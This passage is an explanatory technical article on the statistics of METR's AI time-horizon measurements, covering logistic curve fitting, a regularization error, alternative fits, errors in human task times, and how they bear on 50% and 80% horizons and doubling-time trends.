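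Li and colleagues also varied the fitting choices and found that the optimizer's starting point affected the result. On the rebuilt Chinchilla data, an optimizer that started from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly where it began, even though a search from the full grid found a better fit. A replication that started from the published constants could therefore have appeared to confirm them.

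## The logistic curve behind AI time horizons

The choice of curve and fitting method also affects time horizons. METR reads each horizon off a curve with only two parameters. For the most capable AI systems, a handful of long tasks largely determine where that curve crosses 50%.

### From passes and fails to a horizon

METR introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 test suite in January 2026. Its 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, come from three collections. The 66 SWAA tasks take a person between a second and about a minute each, and the 157 HCAST tasks take from minutes to many hours. The five RE-Bench tasks are machine-learning problems that take about a working day or more. No task is longer than 30 hours.

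To get a human time for each task, METR hires skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry gives the formula that turns these results into a horizon. For a task that takes humans time t, the AI system's chance of success is:

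p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve. Putting the two expressions together gives a simpler form:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and β for each AI system separately by maximizing a weighted log-likelihood, summed over tasks:

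Σ w·[S·log p + (1 − S)·log(1 − p)]

S is the share of runs on a task that the AI system passed, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 20 similar tasks therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family with one task, instead of 20 times as much. METR bootstraps the confidence interval in stages, redrawing families, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks. Reproducing all the results takes about 300,000 fits.

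The curve describes an average over tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed in every run on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

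### How the slope sets the 80% horizon

Someone who needs reliable work may care more about the 80% horizon, which METR reads off the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1, but 1 hour 11 minutes when β is 0.6. The second case is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was the longest of any AI system in Barry's analysis. The table shows the success rates that the two slopes imply.

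| Human time | Success rate, β = 1 | Success rate, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 29% | 37% |

The further a reliability level is from 50%, the more its horizon depends on the slope. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 7 minutes for the steeper curve and 20 seconds for the flatter one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In its note on the limits of the method, METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to be very rare. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI system would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

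The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an AI system improves on tasks near its 20% horizon, its 80% horizon can fall, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve.

### Failures on easy tasks

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, but the logistic curve allows for few such failures. Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on a group of short tasks, but the AI system passes only 90% of its runs. Under maximum likelihood, each failure adds −ln(0.001), or 6.9, to the fitting loss, ten times what it would add if the predicted success rate were 50%. The average loss per run on these tasks is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a curve that predicts 90%. The optimizer can reduce this loss by flattening the curve, even if the fit to longer tasks gets slightly worse.

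Flattening the curve also moves the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose the data firmly establish that an AI system passes 75% of three-hour tasks, so any fitted curve has to go through that point. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 9 hours and 80% at 2 hours 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, it reaches 50% at 18.7 hours and 80% at 1 hour 51 minutes. So a few failures on trivial tasks can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% one. Plenty of results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would show which curve is right, but the suite has no tasks that long.

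To see how much this mattered, Barry took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and counted every run on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. So a quarter of the 12-hour figure came from failures on those short tasks. No other AI system's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the end of the suite.

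### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code flattened the curves further by mistake. It included regularization, a penalty that discourages large parameter values, and so maximized:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

Statisticians often use such penalties to keep small samples from producing extreme estimates. Here, the penalty pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success.

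Flattening the curve made strong AI systems' 50% horizons too long and weak systems' too short. The direction of the error depends on which part of the curve the data fix. A strong system passes most tasks, so the data mainly fix its curve above 50%, and flattening moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks, as in the three-hour example. A weak system fails most tasks. If the data fix its curve at 25% success on three-minute tasks, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.6 shortens the horizon from 1 minute to 29 seconds.

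Correcting the mistake reduced recent AI systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In February, METR had listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, and the corrected figure was 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizons generally rose, with a larger effect on earlier systems. METR's code still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Nobody defends the old specification, just as nobody defends the optimizer that stopped too early in the Chinchilla study. The gap between the February and March figures therefore does not measure how far reasonable analysts would disagree, which Barry measured separately.

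### Ten other ways to fit the same results

Barry refitted the data with a range of alternatives, several of which give occasional failures on easy tasks less influence.

| Method | Difference from METR's fit |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Uses one value of β for all AI systems |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies p by 0.995, which allows for one failure in 200 runs even on trivial tasks |
| Ceiling with correlated runs | Also allows repeated runs on one task to succeed or fail together |
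| Cauchy curve | p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x = β(log h − log t) |
| Weibull curve | p = e^(−(t/λ)^k), which statisticians use for survival times |
| Least squares | Keeps the logistic or Cauchy curve but minimizes squared gaps in success rates |
| Isotonic regression | Assumes only that success never rises with task length |
| Monotone spline | Fits a smooth, flexible curve that never rises |
| Local regression | Fits a line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data |
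| Rolling average | Averages success over tasks within a factor of two in length |

Where the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success, a Cauchy curve with the same h and β predicts 95.4%, so a failure is much less surprising under the Cauchy curve. Least squares also reduces the influence of easy tasks, because if an AI system passes 90% of runs where the curve predicts 99.9%, the squared gap is only 0.01.

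For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest reasonable estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest for the 50% horizon and about twice the lowest for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other AI systems generally varied less. Most alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. METR's published figures for these systems are near the top of the range for the 50% horizon and near the bottom for the 80% horizon, as one would expect if failures on easy tasks were flattening the curves.

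The confidence intervals are wide enough to contain most of these estimates. Barry concludes that the selection of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Dropping the family weights or leaving out the SWAA tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%.

Barry then tested the methods on held-out data, leaving out one family of tasks at a time for each AI system. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the remaining tasks in the family could be nearly identical to the missing one. The shared slope performed best by both squared error and likelihood. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits came next, performing about equally well.

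The regularization mistake had led Barry to try this specification. Pulling slopes towards zero has little justification, but pulling them towards their average might help, since each AI system's own slope is a noisy estimate. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and in the limit every system has the same slope.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with their own held-out tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores. The exception was one of the scores used to evaluate the 50% horizon directly, the version that counts every task equally. So there is strong evidence that a shared slope predicts success better, and slightly weaker evidence that it gives better 50% horizons.

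The choice makes a considerable difference for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates, worked back from percentages in Barry's note, are rounded to five minutes.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's fit) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

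The logistic fit that best predicts results on held-out tasks gives a 50% horizon about 30% below the published one. Because this fit uses the same slope for every AI system, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, here about 19%. The fit therefore can't show whether newer systems have become more reliable on tasks well within their reach.

METR has said that a spline, which is more flexible than a logistic curve, would be better in principle, but that there aren't enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and that it wanted a method people could easily understand. Barry's splines did not beat the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because each AI system had its own spline. Their own flexible curves use one shape for all the systems and beat the shared-slope baseline on held-out tasks. These curves also moved some older systems'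 horizons outside METR's confidence intervals, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI systems.

### Few tasks at the lengths that matter

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025 the leading AI systems had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

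The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in METR's first paper. It passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, and it failed all of them, which lowered the estimate. A logistic curve can't stay near 60% and then drop abruptly to zero, so the fitted curve ran below the observed success rates for tasks between half an hour and two hours. Someone looking only at the success rates might have put the horizon at about two hours.

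Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its AI system in skills that hackers could misuse. If so, the zero reflected a gap in one subject rather than a limit on task length. This is speculation, but six tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The critic also pointed out that METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A developer could train its AI system on similar problems, deliberately or not, and one or two extra successes among 14 tasks would noticeably raise the horizon. Developers were already working hard to improve their systems at coding and machine learning for commercial reasons, so the suite might overstate progress in other areas.

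The prompts and solutions of 34 tasks in the newer suite are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When Barry excluded these tasks, most AI systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that came from RE-Bench. On four of the five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. In RE-Bench tasks, a model tries to get the best possible result on some measure, such as speed, and Opus 4.6 also does well at that kind of work in other tests. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

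That explanation clears Anthropic of cheating but supports the critic's point about sample size, because four tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour difference. The effects of the choices also add up. Barry's figures imply that combining two reasonable choices, a shared slope and private tasks only, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 5 hours 45 minutes, less than half the published estimate.

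The problem gets worse as AI systems become able to complete nearly all the tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026) didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR acknowledged that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, so measuring stronger AI systems would require longer tasks.

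Once an AI system passes more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is an extrapolation. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a system passes 75% of them. The formula gives a horizon of 48 hours if the slope is 1 and 100 hours if it is 0.6, and no task is long enough to check either figure. If the system passed every run on every task, the likelihood would keep rising as h increased, so the fit would give no finite horizon.

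When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newer measurements.

### Whether the logistic curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* also suggested that exponential growth in horizons follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. To test this, the critic fixed β at 0.7 and estimated each horizon from the AI system's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had passed. The horizons still rose along a straight line on a log chart.

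For a fixed slope, this is what the mathematics requires. The log-likelihood reaches its maximum when the weighted total of predicted successes equals the weighted total of actual ones:

Σ w·p = Σ w·S

Raising h raises every p, so only one value of h gives the right total. Two AI systems with the same weighted score get the same horizon, even if one passes the short tasks and the other passes the long ones. The critic meant this as an objection, but fixing the slope also removes the odd result for Opus 4.6, because turning failures on easy tasks into successes can then only raise the horizon. Since the shared slope did best on held-out tasks, each system's pattern of passes and failures seems to add more noise than information about its slope.

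A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve wasn't responsible for the trend. The employee had replaced it with a straight line in the logarithm of task length, and the horizons still grew exponentially, although some of the individual fits were very bad. Another commenter had estimated horizons by local regression, which uses only tasks close to the length in question. The overall trend was similar, but the confidence intervals were wider, because the logistic curve also uses tasks far from the 50% point. The critic then leaned towards accepting that the logistic fit didn't matter.

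This is partly because the rise is so large. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and lowering the last horizon by 35% removes only 0.6 of a doubling. The curve matters more over a short period, since the same correction at the end of a sixfold increase removes 0.6 of 2.6 doublings.

The METR employee gave a different explanation for the exponential. The tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and AI systems' average scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. If the spread were perfectly even, from a shortest task t₁ to a longest task t₂, an AI system that passed everything below its horizon and nothing above it would have an average score S equal to the fraction of the logarithmic range below h. Rearranging gives:

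h = t₁·(t₂/t₁)^S

Each fixed gain in the score then multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. For tasks from one second to 30 hours, a gain of six percentage points doubles it. Results on the real suite were close to this pattern. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon. It had about three times the horizon of OpenAI's o3, which scored 66%.

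The formula doesn't guarantee exponential growth over time. If scores had stopped rising, horizons would have stopped growing too, and replacing the logistic curve would not have changed that. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an August 2026 post, describes the horizon as roughly an exponential of the total score. But it points out that if hours were units of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from under 5 hours to about 12, would be a larger advance than all previous progress in AI combined, even though it was a modest gain in average score.

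In the 2025 discussion, one of METR's researchers responded to a similar objection by saying that doubling the horizon might not make an AI system feel twice as useful. A user might have to step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because the AI system had written more code and failed in more complicated ways. The researcher still defended the logarithmic scale, arguing that people naturally break a complex task into several simpler ones, so each added level of complexity multiplies the time it takes.

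## Human working time as the measure of difficulty

METR's curve also assumes that tasks get harder for AI systems at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Rearranging the formula for p makes this visible:

odds of failure = (1 − p)/p = (t/h)^β

If β is 0.6, a task that takes people ten times as long has about four times the odds of failure, because 10^0.6 is about 4. The formula makes this true at every task length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds exactly as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

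METR could have avoided this assumption by not measuring difficulty in hours. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. If only the strongest students get a question right, it is probably hard. But the resulting scores have no natural unit, and an ability of 2.3 means nothing to most people. Tying the scores to human time gives them a unit that anyone can understand. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring, and they mention the Lexile Framework for reading tests as an earlier example. Anchoring works only if human time has a stable relationship with difficulty for AI systems, so they checked whether that relationship is a straight line.

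### Letting the line bend

Their first specification replaces the logarithm of human time with a function of it, f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − β·f(log t)

Here f is a monotone spline, which can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others but never falls. All 26 AI systems share the same f and β, and only their abilities differ, so f can be read as a conversion from human time to difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the model reduces to Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, the shared-slope logistic fit. Any improvement over that baseline must therefore come from allowing f to be nonlinear.

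The second specification is an item-response fit. It gives every task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The spline now gives the average difficulty of tasks of a certain length, and the other two terms allow a family of tasks, or a single task, to be easier or harder than that average. Each task's estimated difficulty combines the results of every AI system that attempted it with the average for its length. The fit also allows for repeated runs on one task succeeding or failing together, so eight runs on the same task count for less than eight independent results. To get the success rate at a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the whole spread of difficulty at that length.

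The tests on held-out task families used four scores, each under three weightings. The log score and the Brier score measure the accuracy of the predicted success rates on all the tasks. The other two evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. If an AI system's true success rate on a task is p, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − p) when the task is inside the horizon and 0.2p when it is outside. These are equal when p is 0.8, so the average penalty is lowest when the horizon is set where the true success rate is 80%.

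Much of the gain over the baseline in these tests came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The difference was too uncertain to establish an improvement for most individual systems, so the evidence comes from pooling them. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new estimates change the time horizons of earlier systems more than those of the latest ones.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

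The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that interval, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI system.

Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length adds only a fifth as much difficulty between 3 and 30 minutes as it does above 30 minutes. The gain in ability that raises one system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would then raise another's only from 30 minutes to about 48.

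The flat stretch also makes horizons harder to estimate, because a small error in ability produces a large error in time. With the same illustrative slope, an error that would raise a horizon by 20% elsewhere would multiply it by 2.5 here. This helps explain why some of the older systems' horizons changed so much under the new fits.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest a chart that would reveal the problem by showing the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, such as 4 or 15 minutes, for AI systems in order of release. In the baseline fit, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes stay the same distance apart in log-odds because the functional form requires it. In the item-response fit, they bunch together. An AI system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates on tasks of every length.

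Human time is still a good predictor of difficulty over the METR suite as a whole, but not for every kind of task. METR found only a low correlation between human time and success in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant work. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between success and the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software work, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. The note's author still doesn't know why. Even where human time does predict difficulty, tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI systems from one domain to another, and horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

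The line may also not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the data ended. It could have another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. METR's November 2026 update added tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the relationship needs checking again at those lengths.

### Ability scores that reproduce METR's chart

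If f bends, one would expect METR's straight-line fit to give a distorted picture of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found something odder. They took the ability scores from their item-response fit, without converting them into time, and chose two constants, u and v, to bring them as close as possible to METR's horizons:

log₂(METR's horizon) ≈ u + v·ability

The ability scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The item-response fit's own time horizons matched METR's less well.

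Converting an ability into a horizon requires inverting f to find the task length with the corresponding difficulty. METR's formula treats f as a straight line, so this step only changes the units. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's fit may have been estimating general ability on the suite rather than the intended quantity, the task length at which success falls to 50%.

This agrees with the algebra of the shared-slope fit, in which an AI system's horizon depends only on its weighted total score. That total includes tasks of every length, so a bend in f over a short part of the range barely affects it. The match would not have held if f had been further from a straight line.

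An R² of 0.996 allows the two series to differ somewhat on individual AI systems. If the horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical gap between the series would be about 14%, which is small compared with METR's confidence intervals.

None of these fits uses release dates, so they cannot have created the growth over time, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth looks exponential. But an AI system with a 4-minute horizon on METR's chart may not complete 4-minute tasks half the time, even if the figure is a good measure of its ability. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f really bends, the straight-line estimate shouldn't be called a time horizon.

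### How far the human times stray

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured human time well. Barry tested this by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. By Barry's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be more accurate, falling within a factor of about 1.65 in 80% of cases. But many tasks have fewer than four successful attempts, and METR acknowledges that most of the longer ones have none.

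Random errors in recorded times make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that take 8 hours, 5 that take 16 hours and none that take longer. Each recorded time has a 60% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being half the true value and a 20% chance of being double. On average, 7 tasks will have a recorded time of 16 hours, and 4 of those will really be 8-hour tasks. Another task will have a recorded time of 32 hours, although no task is that long. This happens even though the errors are symmetric, because the suite has 20 8-hour tasks that could be recorded as 16 hours and no 32-hour tasks that could be.

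An AI system that passes a task whose recorded time is too long gets too much credit, which tends to make the 50% horizons of the strongest systems too long. The 80% horizons tend to be too short for almost all systems. A capable system may fail a task recorded as taking 20 minutes because the task really takes two hours, and a few such failures have a large effect where the curve predicts success.

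As a first, crude correction, Barry lowered every recorded time above 8 hours to 8 hours. This reduced recent AI systems' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some stayed above 8 hours, which Barry takes as a sign that tasks with wildly overestimated times aren't responsible for the long horizons. This is only moderately reassuring, because no task in the corrected data is longer than 8 hours, so any horizon above that is an extrapolation.

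The second correction, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), starts from the fact that one can add noise to data but can't remove it:

1. Add random errors to the recorded times, with a variance λ times that of the errors they are thought to contain already.
2. Refit the horizons, using 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
3. Fit the curve: horizon = observed horizon × e^(gλ), where g measures how fast added noise lengthens the horizon.
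4. Set λ to −1, which would cancel the original errors.

For Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's usual fit, the correction reduces the 50% horizon by 36%. This implies that g is about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average. The table shows the corrected 50% horizons for several fits, rounded to five minutes.

| Fit | Before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
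|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's fit) | 12 h | 7 h 40 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 5 min | 5 h 10 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 50 min | 5 h 15 min |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 50 min | 5 h 35 min |

The correction reduced the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 44% to 15%. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore have come from differences in how errors in the human times affect them. The shared slope needed the smallest correction, which is another point in its favor. But all four corrections assume the same amount of noise, so their agreement doesn't show that this amount is right.

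The uncertainty is also wide. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. With local regression, some of the noisy fits never crossed 50%, so they had no horizon to correct. Overall, Barry thinks errors in task length might be inflating the best AI systems' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Barry also thinks the 80% horizons should perhaps rise by 20%, with a plausible range of zero to 50%.

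The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for AI systems before Claude Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the end of the trend. In its note, METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that systematic errors in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Why the doubling time moves so little

Some errors affect all the human times in the same way. METR times skilled professionals, but the best engineers would be faster. METR also says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it times know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise METR's human times by about 25%.

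Errors in measured task length do not affect the doubling time if they multiply every task's length by the same factor. In METR's formula, a task's length t and a model's time horizon h affect the predicted success rate only through the ratio t/h. If every t doubles, every fitted h doubles too, while the success rates and slopes stay the same, so the trend moves up by one doubling without getting steeper.

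The trend gets steeper if the error grows with task length. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks, but the overestimate grows steadily on a logarithmic scale until it is fourfold for tasks 10,000 times as long. The recorded times then span a factor of 40,000, or 15.3 doublings, while the true times span a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If horizons grew across the whole range, their doubling time would seem only 13% shorter than it really was, because the fourfold error adds just two doublings to the true 13.3.

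As with the choice of curve, the error matters more over a short period. If the measured horizon rises sixfold, but the last measurement is twice what it should be, the true doubling time is 63% longer than the measured one.

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounted for uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and the trend. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time barely changed, as expected from the algebra. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

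The reanalysis also included failed human attempts, because someone giving up on a task after five hours is some evidence that the task takes more than five hours. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. Still, including failures shifts the horizons in the opposite direction to Barry's correction, so it would be wrong to treat 12 hours as an upper limit for Opus 4.6 just because most of the alternative curves gave lower figures.

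Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, in which case their times would understate how long an average professional would need. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows, and the doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR for it.

### A typical task or a random one

Even with perfect human times, two tasks that both take people an hour may not be equally hard for an AI system. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used another item-response fit to estimate how much they differ:

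log(p/(1 − p)) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong AI systems from weak ones. It plays the same role as METR's slope, but METR estimates one slope for each AI system, while Moss estimates one discrimination value for each task. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and individual tasks are scattered widely around that line. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task about 22 times as long.

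"The length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time" can mean two things. It might be the length at which the system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. Or it might be the length at which the system would pass 80% of attempts on tasks chosen at random. Moss calls the second version marginal. It is more useful for someone who wants to know how often an AI system will succeed, since real work includes unusually hard tasks.

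A simple example shows why the two versions agree at 50% but differ at 80%. Suppose half the tasks of each length have seven times the typical odds of success, and the other half have one-seventh the typical odds.

| Success on a typical task | Success on the easier half | Success on the harder half | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 36% | 66% |

At a 50% success rate, the gains on easier tasks cancel the losses on harder ones. At 80%, success on easier tasks can rise by at most 20 percentage points, while success on harder ones falls by 44. The AI system therefore passes 80% of random tasks only if they are shorter than its typical-task horizon.

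In Moss's fit, 80% horizons were roughly ten times longer on typical tasks than on random ones, and the gap was larger for some AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss interpreted METR's method as measuring success on typical tasks, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstated practical ability about tenfold.

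A gap like this raises or lowers the whole trend, so it affects forecasts less than it affects statements about current systems. Assuming exponential growth, Moss's average date for reaching an 80% horizon of one month was February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original time-horizon paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version. When METR fits its curve, the data at one hour include every run on every task of about that length, however easy or hard the task is. The hard tasks have therefore lowered the success rate and flattened the curve. METR never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at a given length, so its results do not describe a typical task.

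Kwa also argued that correcting METR's figure should raise it. Errors in the human times flatten the curve further, which makes the 80% horizon too short even as a measure of success on random tasks. Removing those errors would give a longer random-task horizon, and also removing the real differences in difficulty would give a still longer horizon for typical tasks. In the version of Moss's analysis that Kwa was discussing, METR's figure for the most recent AI system was 42 minutes and Moss's typical-task figure was around 110 minutes, which fits this ordering. But Moss's random-task figure was only about 5 minutes, and Kwa wasn't sure why it was so low.

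Scatter in difficulty alone can't explain the gap between a system's random-task and typical-task horizons. Consider the case of an AI system that passes every task below a certain difficulty and fails every task above it. If one standard deviation of difficulty is worth a factor of 4.7 in time, the system's random-task horizon at 80% would be 3.7 times shorter than its typical-task horizon. A more gradual curve would make the gap smaller, so the rest of the observed gap must come from another part of the fit. One candidate is variation in discrimination, because tasks that barely distinguish strong systems from weak ones keep the average success rate near 50% even when they are short.

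Barry, who had built a similar Bayesian fit (one that combines the data with explicit prior assumptions), agreed with Moss that the random-task version is the right one. But Barry's 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice METR's published figures. Barry suspected that Moss's were so much lower because Moss had included tasks with only estimated human times when measuring the scatter. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. If a researcher guesses 30 minutes for a task that takes two hours, AI systems will do worse on it than its recorded length suggests, and the fit will treat the error as extra difficulty.

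Barry's noise figures suggest that this could matter a good deal. If the scatter for tasks with estimated times had a standard deviation equal to a factor of 4.7, errors in the estimates would account for nearly half of the variance. Without those errors, the standard deviation would be a factor of about 3.1.

The fits by Nguyen and Fithian are also evidence against a tenfold overstatement. Their item-response fit averages over all tasks of the same length, so its horizons are random-task horizons. For the strongest AI systems, its success curves are nearly the same as the shared-slope logistic curves. Those logistic curves give Claude Opus 4.6 a longer 80% horizon than METR published.

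In the discussion, Moss accepted that METR's figure doesn't measure success on typical tasks, but didn't agree that it measures success on random tasks, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty. The public data contain only one human time per task. Moss thinks this is too little to separate errors in those times from real differences in difficulty, so estimates of the 80% horizon still depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

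## Exponential, levelling off or accelerating: the trend over time

METR's doubling times come from a second fit. The first gives each AI system a horizon, and the second relates those horizons to release dates:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here d is the release date in months and b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. METR uses only AI systems that had the longest horizon to date when they were released. The formula assumes exponential growth.

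In its March 2025 paper, METR compared the exponential trend with two alternatives: a linear trend, in which horizons grow by the same number of minutes every month, and a hyperbolic trend, in which they grow so fast that they reach infinity at a finite date. METR reports that the exponential fitted the horizons of AI systems released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than either.

Three AI systems are enough to see why. On METR's original suite, GPT-2 (February 2019) had a horizon of about 2 seconds, GPT-4 (March 2023) about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 59 minutes. The table shows the horizon each kind of curve gives for GPT-4 when it passes exactly through the other two systems' horizons.

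| Curve through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Straight line, h = a + b·d | 40 minutes |
| Exponential, h = a·2^(b·d) | 5 minutes |
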